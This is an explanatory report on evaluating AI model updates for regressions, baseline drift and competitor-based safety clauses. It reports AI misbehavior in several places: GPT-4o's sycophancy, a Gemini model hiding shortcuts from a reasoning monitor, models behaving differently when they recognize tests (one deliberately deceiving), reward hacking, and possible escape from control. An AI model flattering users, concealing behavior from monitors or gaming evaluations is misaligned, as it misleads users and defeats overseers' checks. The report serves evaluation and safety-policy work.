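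Many developers want to know this share of bad updates among accepted ones, and the 5% error rate of a non-inferiority test doesn't provide it. BRIDGE is also stricter than a non-inferiority test, which lets a slightly worse model through. BRIDGE counts even a tie as a failure, so it would reject a cheaper model that was exactly as safe as the old one.

BRIDGE offers less protection in other ways. It evaluates updates on one overall metric, so a gain on most cases could hide a loss on a subset. The update it deploys may differ from the ones it evaluated, and Sunaryono treats the 5th percentile as a decision score, not as a confidence bound. The evidence comes from small classifiers on tabular data, where an update meant a new decision threshold or a different mixture of models. For a language model, the method seems best suited to settings that are similarly easy to change, such as the threshold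 of a safety filter.

### Individual answers that get worse

A candidate can pass on every slice and still give wrong answers where the old model gave right ones. If the new assistant corrects 50 of the old one's mistakes on a slice of 1,000 cases but fails 30 that the old one got right, its score still rises by 2 percentage points. All five updates that Sheng and Lu examined introduced errors of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also cite *MUSCLE* (2024), in which Echterhoff and colleagues documented the same problem in language models and in the add-ons that developers had trained for them.

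New failures can matter more than old ones because people have built their work around what the model already does well. A user who has learned that the assistant handles database backups correctly may no longer check them. The paired results already show which answers are newly wrong, so a developer can report their number next to the change in the average score and set a separate limit for the serious ones.

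Some differences between the old and new models' answers are due to chance. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, it will be right on the first attempt and wrong on the second in 21% of pairs of attempts (0.7 × 0.3), even without an update. Running the old model twice shows how many changes to expect from chance, and only changes beyond that number are evidence about the new model.

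### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

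The update generally did well in standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the harm was missing from the list of slices and scores described above, and a stricter statistical test would not have helped. The A/B test may have favored sycophancy, since OpenAI notes that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. If so, a larger test would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

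OpenAI often tests many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them into one model. The changes in this update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the effects of separate changes may not add up, a developer has to test the combined model it intends to release.

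Being able to return to the previous version limited the damage. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgments, even when the metrics look good. This is less rigorous than fixing every score in advance, but it is sensible when the list of scores may be incomplete.

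### Shortcuts that the monitor stopped seeing

A score can also improve because the new model hides the behavior better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

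A monitor that reads the reasoning would have reported the 61% fall as an improvement. If the two percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, the total fell by only about 46%, and the number of hidden shortcuts rose by about 77%. The share of shortcuts that the monitor missed would have more than tripled after training, so even the ratio between the two rates would have been wrong.

Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The case also means that a developer comparing releases needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on the model's own account, such as checking which files an agent changed. It also helps to know whether the new model's training put pressure on its reasoning in a way that the old model's did not.

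### Predecessors in system cards

Developers publish many of these comparisons in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is unusually direct about regressions. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and most of the comparisons below concern Mythos 5.1, which has fewer.

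| Behavior | Compared with | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behavior overall | Claude Opus 5 | Slightly worse |
| Misaligned behavior overall | Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 | Better |
| Undesirable answers to single harmful requests | Recent Claude models | Somewhat more frequent |
| Handling of longer harmful conversations | Mythos 5 | About the same |
| Honesty under pressure | Recent Claude models | Worse |
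| Ignoring explicit constraints or falsely reporting success | Previous models | Less frequent |

The card's executive summary uses words such as "slight" and "somewhat" and gives no margin for how large a regression is acceptable. A reader can learn from it what changed, but not whether the model passed a non-inferiority test.

When Anthropic tested the model on its claude.ai service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. A comparison should therefore include both models in the configurations users will encounter.

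Anthropic also raised its absolute estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, even though the new model did better than Mythos 5 on the behavioral audit. It cited increased uncertainty after incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity tests. Something similar happened in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, an online summary of that model's system card, quotes Anthropic as calling it the company's best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, and also as saying that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaved less often, but because it was more capable, it could do more harm when it did.

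Other cards also show both gains and losses. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but was slightly worse at resisting harmful system prompts and "prefill", where someone else writes the start of the model's answer. Its answers were also discouraging or moralizing slightly more often. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol also had mixed results. Since most updates seem to make something worse, a card that lists no regressions may reflect a narrow set of tests.

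### When a model recognizes the test

All these comparisons assume that models behave the same in tests as in use. But a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and newer models can be better at recognizing tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 wrote significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Anthropic also reported significant test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words.

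A comparison can favor the wrong model if one model recognizes tests more often than the other. Suppose that neither model misbehaves when it recognizes a test. The old model recognizes 10% of tests and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, so its measured rate is 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%. The new model recognizes 60% and misbehaves in 8% of the rest, so its measured rate is 0.4 × 8%, or 3.2%. The new model appears 29% safer, but in real use it misbehaves 60% more often. Adding more cases of the same kind would make the measured rates more precise but would not correct the error.

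The error can also go the other way. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that awareness of being tested sometimes made models act less safely. In one case, a model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and ought to pass. Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the scenarios reduced sabotage. A commenter on the post asks whether Gemini 3.1 showed more scheming-related reasoning than its predecessors because it was less well aligned or because it was better at noticing opportunities to scheme. A difference in test scores isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

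An old test can become unusable when a new model recognizes it. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for a crime. The model had often said that it recognized the scenarios, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations. Earlier cards had reported results from these scenarios, so readers lost a comparison with previous models.

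Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks, as OpenAI did for Astra. They can also measure how often each model recognizes the tests and report that rate next to the result. Dropping the recognized cases is risky, because the model's output may not reveal every case it recognized, and the remaining cases may be those where it had the least opportunity to do harm.

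## Keeping the guarantee over many updates

A non-inferiority test certifies one release, but developers replace their models repeatedly. If each approved model becomes the baseline for the next, a problem called baseline drift can occur, in which every release passes its test but the total change has no limit.

Suppose that each version of the coding assistant may be up to 5% more harmful than the one before. After k releases, the guarantee is only

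R(latest) ≤ 1.05^k × R(original)

Over twenty releases, the permitted rate of destructive actions rises 2.65-fold, from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 2.65, and over fifty it rises more than elevenfold. Additive margins also accumulate. A margin of 0.5 in 10,000 per release permits a rate of 11 in 10,000 after twenty releases.

A developer is unlikely to use up the full margin every time, because a test at the 5% level passes a model at the edge of the margin only one time in twenty. Smaller losses are harder to stop. If the test has an 80% chance of passing a model exactly as good as its predecessor, it will pass a model that has used up half the margin about 34% of the time. Testing four times as many cases raises that figure to 80%, because the test correctly concludes that the loss is within the margin. More data therefore makes each verdict more accurate but doesn't stop small losses from adding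 up. Twenty releases that are each 2.5% worse than the one before raise harm by 64%.

Test errors also accumulate. If a developer submits twenty models that should all fail, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If only four of the twenty should fail, the chance that at least one of those four passes is 19%.

### Biocreep in drug trials

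Drug researchers call the same problem biocreep. Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is easier to take or has fewer side effects. But after a series of non-inferiority trials, each comparing a new drug with the most recently accepted one, an ineffective or even harmful drug could count as effective.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated such series to find out what causes biocreep. They examined how the quality of new drugs changes over time, which drug serves as the comparator, how the analysis handles uncertainty about the comparator's effect, and whether that effect changes between trials. Biocreep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed, which violates the constancy assumption. That exception matters for AI because users' tasks change quickly.

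Badly run trials also make drift more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. If 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups' results become more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. An A/B test of two AI models has the same weakness if the system sends some of the new model's users to the old one.

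Drug regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the standard drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. If each drug had to preserve only half of its immediate predecessor's effect, three generations could leave an eighth of the original benefit. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine prevention, therefore recommends tying margins at least partly to the trials that first compared the standard drug with a placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids a chain of comparisons by testing several treatment lengths in one trial instead of shortening the treatment one step at a time. AI developers can easily make a similar side-by-side comparison, since they can store every old model and run them all on the same fresh cases.

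### Fixed and rolling baselines compared

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated biocreep in software that diagnoses disease. They scored each model on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update had to be within 5 percentage points of the baseline on both measures and better on at least one.

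In the first simulation, each proposed model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Each update looks like a reasonable trade, but two in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower. In the second, the proposed models improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved model over 50 runs.

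| Approval rule | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved model, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

The rolling baseline failed when models slowly got worse, and the fixed baseline failed when they improved and then declined. The first model in the second simulation was weak, so later models could lose most of their gains and still pass. Comparing each new model with every approved model worked in both simulations.

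The rule in the last row tests a candidate against the approved models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 consecutive periods. Each test uses part of this budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the 15-period window. The limit applies only within each window, so a hundred periods could still bring more than one bad approval. If the window never ended, the budget would run down until the rule approved almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

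The budget also delays good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the approved model on both measures, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% with the budget, 77.1% with the rolling baseline and 79.0% with no test.

### Reference resets during training

Drift can also happen within a single training run if the developer resets the reference model, as NVIDIA did in *Scaling Up RL*. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) also uses a moving reference, which it describes as standard practice.

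If the reward r stays fixed, the exact solution of the KL-anchored objective shows what resets do. Each round of training multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Writing ∝ for "equal after rescaling",

π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(2r/β)

π_k ∝ π_ref · exp(k·r/β) = π_ref · exp(r/(β/k))

So k rounds at penalty β have the same ideal solution as one round at β/k. Take the coding assistant that deletes files 10% of the time when a disk is full, with a reward of 1 for deleting, 0 for asking, and β = 1:

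| Round | Deletes files | KL from the current reference, in nats | KL from the original, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

Each round moves the assistant at most 0.12 nats from its current reference, but after five rounds it deletes files almost every time. The five steps add up to only 0.42 nats, far less than the assistant's total divergence from the original baseline, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Likelihood-ratio caps are easier to track over many rounds because they multiply. Five rounds with a cap of 1.5 each guarantee an overall cap of 7.6.

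Developers have good reasons to reset. NVIDIA's researchers did so when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. Scores had become unstable by the end of the first of eight training runs and improved again after a reset. The final model beat its starting point by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding, but the researchers also added data and changed the rewards, so these gains don't measure the effect of resets alone.

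*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the source of the derivation above, isolates that effect on a summarization task. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not improve (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them). On general instructions, the largest of three models did worse with resets (49.2%) than with an ordinary KL penalty (52.8%).

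The paper also measured reward hacking, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The formula implies that five rounds at β = 0.3 should match one run at β = 0.06. At about that point, the two runs had earned similar training rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher true reward. The paper attributes this to long training within each round, which settles the model where the reward model is more accurate. Resets can therefore reduce reward hacking even though they let the model move further from the original reference. But any claim about the original reference requires comparing the final model with it directly.

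### Fine-tuning by other people

A model can also drift after release, when customers fine-tune it for their own work. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that training on ordinary instructions or school mathematics weakened models' safety behavior. They propose to prepare for this in advance with a method called FRPO. It looks for a policy whose reward stays high for every policy within a set KL divergence of it. In place of the average reward, FRPO maximizes

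−λ · ln( average of exp(−r/λ) )

A small λ gives more weight to the worst answers. Suppose one model always earns a safety score of 0.9, while another earns 1.0 on 90% of answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.9, but with λ = 0.2 the first scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45. A small change to the second model could make its very bad answers common.

The researchers tried 48 combinations of fine-tuning data and settings on a Mistral model. FRPO preserved safety better than ordinary training across this range, and in a separate check the model learned mathematics just as well. When they varied λ, ordinary training gave the higher safety score only at the start, before fine-tuning had changed the model much. FRPO also protected other skills. Two models scored 73% on a mathematics test before fine-tuning on code. Afterwards, the one trained with FRPO scored 64.5% and the other scored 42.3%,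 while their coding scores were about equal.

This is evidence of greater durability, but it doesn't guarantee safety after fine-tuning. Most fine-tuned models ended within 0.3 nats per token of their starting point. Sabbaghi and colleagues used such per-token figures to choose λ, but their theory limits the divergence of complete answers. At 0.3 nats per token, a 100-token answer diverges by 30 nats, more than twice the divergence needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards also doesn't have to stay within any limit. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore treat the result as a new release and test it again.

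### Limiting the total

A developer who plans twenty releases can divide a total error of 5% among them, at 0.25% per test. At 80% power, each test then needs about 2.2 times as many cases as it would at 5%. Dividing the margin takes far more cases, about 400 times as many per test, because each margin is one-twentieth the size.

Testing each release directly against the original baseline avoids dividing the margin. The guarantee

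R(new) ≤ R(original) + margin

then holds however many releases came in between. If the developer has an absolute bound b on the original's risk, every release also inherits the bound b + margin. A wrongly approved model doesn't lower the standard for the next one either, as it would with a rolling baseline. The simulations by Feng and colleagues show why the developer should also compare the candidate with the latest model, or with all approved ones. The costs are keeping the old models in working order, running more of them on every case, and rejecting more good candidates.

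Dividing the error budget equally requires knowing how many updates there will be. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) allows for an unlimited number by giving update r a share of the budget proportional to 1/r². The first update gets about 61% of the budget, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%, and the shares never add up to more than the whole.

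The systems are AI agents that analyze data and make a decision, such as whether to launch a product feature. The harm is a false positive, such as launching a feature that doesn't help, and the limit is an absolute one of 5% of cases where the right answer is no. Before each update, the developer freezes the new version and runs it on freshly simulated data from many scenarios where the right answer is known to be no. The developer deploys the new version only if the upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is at most 4.52% in every scenario. The chance of ever deploying a version whose rate exceeds 4.52% in any tested scenario is then at most 0.5%.

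The lifetime guarantee requires a fairly modest number of simulated datasets. For an update whose true error rate is one percentage point below the limit, the formula requires about 24,000 per scenario if it is the first update, 46,000 if it is the twentieth and 58,000 if it is the hundredth.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on an agent that judges whether two drug products are equivalent and on one that analyzes product experiments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Without checks, error rates reached 9.8% for the first agent and 18.3% for the second. With the method, they stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, while the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given. Under another rule, which approved any version that detected more real effects than the last one, the second agent's error rate reached 81.7% in the worst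 run, because a version that reports effects more often detects more real ones but also makes more false claims.

Developers can get by with even less testing if they confine updates to changes already shown to be valid. Suppose an agent can only follow a fixed set of analysis paths, and a rule that returns yes whenever any path returns yes stays within the error limit. Then the agent stays within the limit too, whichever path it picks, and the developer can replace the language model or rewrite its prompts without a new test. A coding assistant could get similar protection if it could act only through a fixed set of commands, none of which can permanently destroy a file. However, a new ability outside the approved set needs a full assessment.

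The method's guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. In up to 24 of 690 other scenarios, the first agent's error rate exceeded 5%, with a maximum of 5.8%. Sun and colleagues also assume that a version cannot tell simulated studies from real ones, which is doubtful for models that often recognize tests. A 5% error rate is also much easier to check than a rate of 1 in 10,000, especially for harms that nobody can simulate accurately.

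### When to replace the original baseline

An old baseline stops being informative when the work changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier error-control procedures work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues simulated conditions that changed so much that the ranking of the models kept changing. Their budget rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating, because bad updates looked better in certain periods. They recommend checking that rankings are reasonably stable before relying on the rule.

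A developer can rerun the original assistant on current tasks, so a comparison with it can remain valid. But its absolute risk bound came from the old tasks and doesn't apply to the new ones. Making the latest model the new baseline without checking it would start the drift again, so the developer should first measure that model's own risk on current tasks and confirm that the upper bound on that risk meets the absolute standard set at the start. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, this takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, which may be practical once a year but not at every release.

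The absolute standard can drift too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies can review their thresholds periodically to reflect "broader evolutions in societal tolerance for risk". Such a change may be legitimate, but the developer should announce it as a change of standard, not as a routine baseline update.

The old baseline sometimes remains useful for part of the work. If the original assistant can attempt only 30% of today's tasks, the developer can keep it as the baseline for those tasks and set an absolute limit for the other 70%, where the original does no harm only because it cannot do the work.

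## Safety standards that depend on competitors' models

A developer decides when to stop using its own old model as a baseline, but it can't control a competitor's model, which can suddenly lower the standard. Even so, some AI companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, reviewed the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six indicated, some only implicitly, that they compare their models' risk with that of competitors' models.

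### What the companies wrote

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI added a competitor clause in the second version, on April 15, 2025. It applies if another company develops or releases a model at one of the two dangerous levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards in the same area, provided that it:

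- judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI gives no number for a "meaningful" increase, so the margin is a matter of judgment. The conditions also don't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor improves.

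OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, using "any public evidence" of those models' safeguards. The three conditions don't apply to this step, so a competitor's model could change the group's decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), doesn't mention the competitor clause. The existing framework was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The current text may no longer include the 2025 clause, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

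Google DeepMind changed its position twice in 2025. On February 4, it wrote that its adoption of safety protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line on September 22, but the new version still allows weaker security for a model whose abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". This exception is narrower and better justified, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent one is easier to get.

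Meta built the comparison into its danger threshold. Under the framework it published in February 2025, a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". This test can fail when two models would each let a terrorist group carry out the same attack. Withholding only one model would not prevent the attack, so neither counts as critical, even though withholding both would prevent it.

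Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

### Anthropic's changing exception

Anthropic's original exception was much narrower. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 19, 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The company would loosen them only in consultation with government authorities.

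On October 15, 2024, Anthropic extended the exception to any competitor that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The May 14, 2025 version kept this clause.

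Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. Version 3.4, dated July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's plans include maintaining its existing protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. The industry recommendations include stronger defenses against well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt these alone.

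An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behavior creates duties for Anthropic. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or that plausibly caused the pace of AI progress to double.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
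| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the appendix, Anthropic does not commit to delaying if a careless competitor has a highly capable model or is close to having one. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover.

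Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't have enough information to tell whether either condition holds, which it expects to happen often. That uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in place instead of the strong ones.

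Some of the capability thresholds don't depend on competitors' models. Anthropic still uses a 2023 baseline to judge whether a model helps create novel biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026 to meet legal requirements, uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for judging how much a model helps with known biological and chemical weapons. A competitor's release can't change whether a model crosses such a threshold, but it can change the safeguards the company then applies.

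### The case for competitor clauses

OpenAI argues that a careless release by another company would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards may prevent little harm while using substantial resources. For example, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

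Anthropic also argues that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would determine how fast AI advances. Careful companies would fall behind and could no longer contribute safety research or steer the technology toward the public good. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

OpenAI's argument requires a company to show that lowering its safeguards adds little risk. Anthropic's argument could justify going ahead even when the added risk is considerable, if staying at the frontier does enough good. Anthropic's 2024 clause relied on the added risk being small. Its 2026 policy instead requires the company to explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks, and sets no limit on the risk its models may add.

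The fullest defense comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives personal views, not Anthropic's. He is not a disinterested witness: in *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. His main arguments are:

- Some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, not a warning.
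- There may be a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risk is low but can't persuade others that it is high. Anthropic added protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause in such a period would look like crying wolf.
- The old policy distorted risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have forced a damaging pause, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.
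- The old policy implied protection against theft by state-backed attackers, possibly within two years. He sees no plausible way to achieve that in time without a pause or something close to one.

Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone to raise the alarm could someday be the best option, but opposes committing to it in advance. He doesn't believe any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

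OpenAI's conduct six months later partly tests that prediction. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns, and that it had committed in its framework to pause at the Critical level. A two-week pause is too short to refute Karnofsky, but it shows that a company can act on a fixed threshold without waiting for its competitors.

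### Three things a company has to verify

To justify lowering its safeguards, a company has to establish three things. Williams and colleagues explain why each is difficult:

1. **The competitor's model has reached the dangerous level.** Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it was still unsure whether the model required them. A competitor's published results may also come from different tests or exaggerate what its model can do.
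2. **The competitor's safeguards are weaker.** Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and a model's behavior may not reveal all of them. Different techniques can also work equally well.
3. **Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.** The company has to decide what increase is meaningful, which safeguards it could relax, and how far.

If the company overestimates the competitor's abilities or underestimates its safeguards, it may weaken its own safeguards without justification. Commercial pressure encourages both mistakes. Even without that pressure, if the three judgments were independent and each had an 80% chance of being right, all three would be right only about 51% of the time.

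The first two checks are easier when the competitor's model is open-weight, because the company can run the same tests on that model and its own. They are harder for a closed service, and hardest for a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's 2024 clause also covered competitors "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, which would have required a forecast.

### When total risk stays the same

Suppose that 1,000 criminals a year try to use AI for serious cyberattacks. A competitor's open model gives each of them a 10% chance of success. The company's own model is equally capable, but its safeguards reduce the chance to 1%. Whether those safeguards prevent anything depends on what the criminals know and can use:

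| Situation | Attacks with the company's safeguards | Attacks without them |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 can use the open model | 100 | 100 |
| 400 don't know about the open model or can't run it | 64 | 100 |
| All can use the open model, and combining it with the company's unprotected model raises the chance of success to 12% | 100 | 120 |

The company can remove its safeguards without raising total risk only in the first situation. Williams and colleagues question whether criminals will always know which model is riskiest, and whether they can always switch to it easily, especially from a closed service to an open model. They also think that using two models together probably gives criminals some extra help.

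Staying more protective than the competitor isn't enough either. In the second situation, the company could relax its safeguards until criminals using its model succeeded 8% of the time, still below the open model's 10%. Attacks would rise from 64 to 92. Of OpenAI's three conditions, only the one about overall risk would rule this out.

Accidents are different because the people harmed are usually the company's own users, and a competitor's poor record does nothing to protect them. Suppose a competitor's chatbot has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful health advice to 200 of every million each year. The company's chatbot has 50 million users and a rate of 20 per million. The competitor harms 2,000 people a year and the company harms 1,000. If the company lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level, it will harm 10,000, and the total will rise from 3,000 to 12,000.

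In this example, matching the competitor can't reduce the number of people harmed, because it exposes everyone to the higher rate. Even if strict safeguards drove half of the company's users to the competitor, the total harmed would be 7,500, still well below 12,000.

The risk of losing control also adds up across companies. If each carelessly developed model independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models and 5.9% with six. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might also exchange code and strategies, which would increase the combined danger.

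### How standards fall across an industry

Competitor clauses mean that one company's decision can suddenly lower safety standards at others. Suppose five companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and one cuts its rate to 50%. If the other four have clauses like OpenAI's and judge that following would add little risk, they could all drop to just above 50%. They would have to remain more protective than the first company, but its rate would still set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and think it possible unless a government or regulator can intervene.

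Standards can also fall gradually, through the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns of. If companies make ten changes that each raise total risk by 3%, the increases compound to 34%. Drift across the industry is harder to detect than baseline drift within one developer's releases, because a developer can retest its latest model against its first, but no company has the records needed to measure the whole industry's drift.

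Using a competitor's model as a baseline can also leave out the competitor's reasons for accepting a risk. For models below its critical threshold, Meta considers the benefits of a release as well as the risks, so it may accept lighter safeguards on a model it considers especially useful. Another company could then point to Meta's safeguards to justify weakening its own, even if its model offers no comparable benefit.

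Comparisons can also raise standards. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards, which they think supports a "race to the top". However, Anthropic only has to try, and only if the cost is comparable.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 policy

Much of the criticism concerns broken trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, even though it had reserved the right to change its policy. He credits the company for admitting the change in advance, but thinks the change will make future coordination harder.

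Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for making the promise.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He says he always saw the first policy as a version to improve on. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, responding to a post that supported the change, wrote that the company had misjudged how favorable conditions would be for regulation and coordination. He argued that the new commitments still carry some weight because they include more verifiable transparency and involve third parties. Habryka objected that a company can't find out which firm commitments work by trying different ones, because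 commitments it is experimenting with aren't firm.

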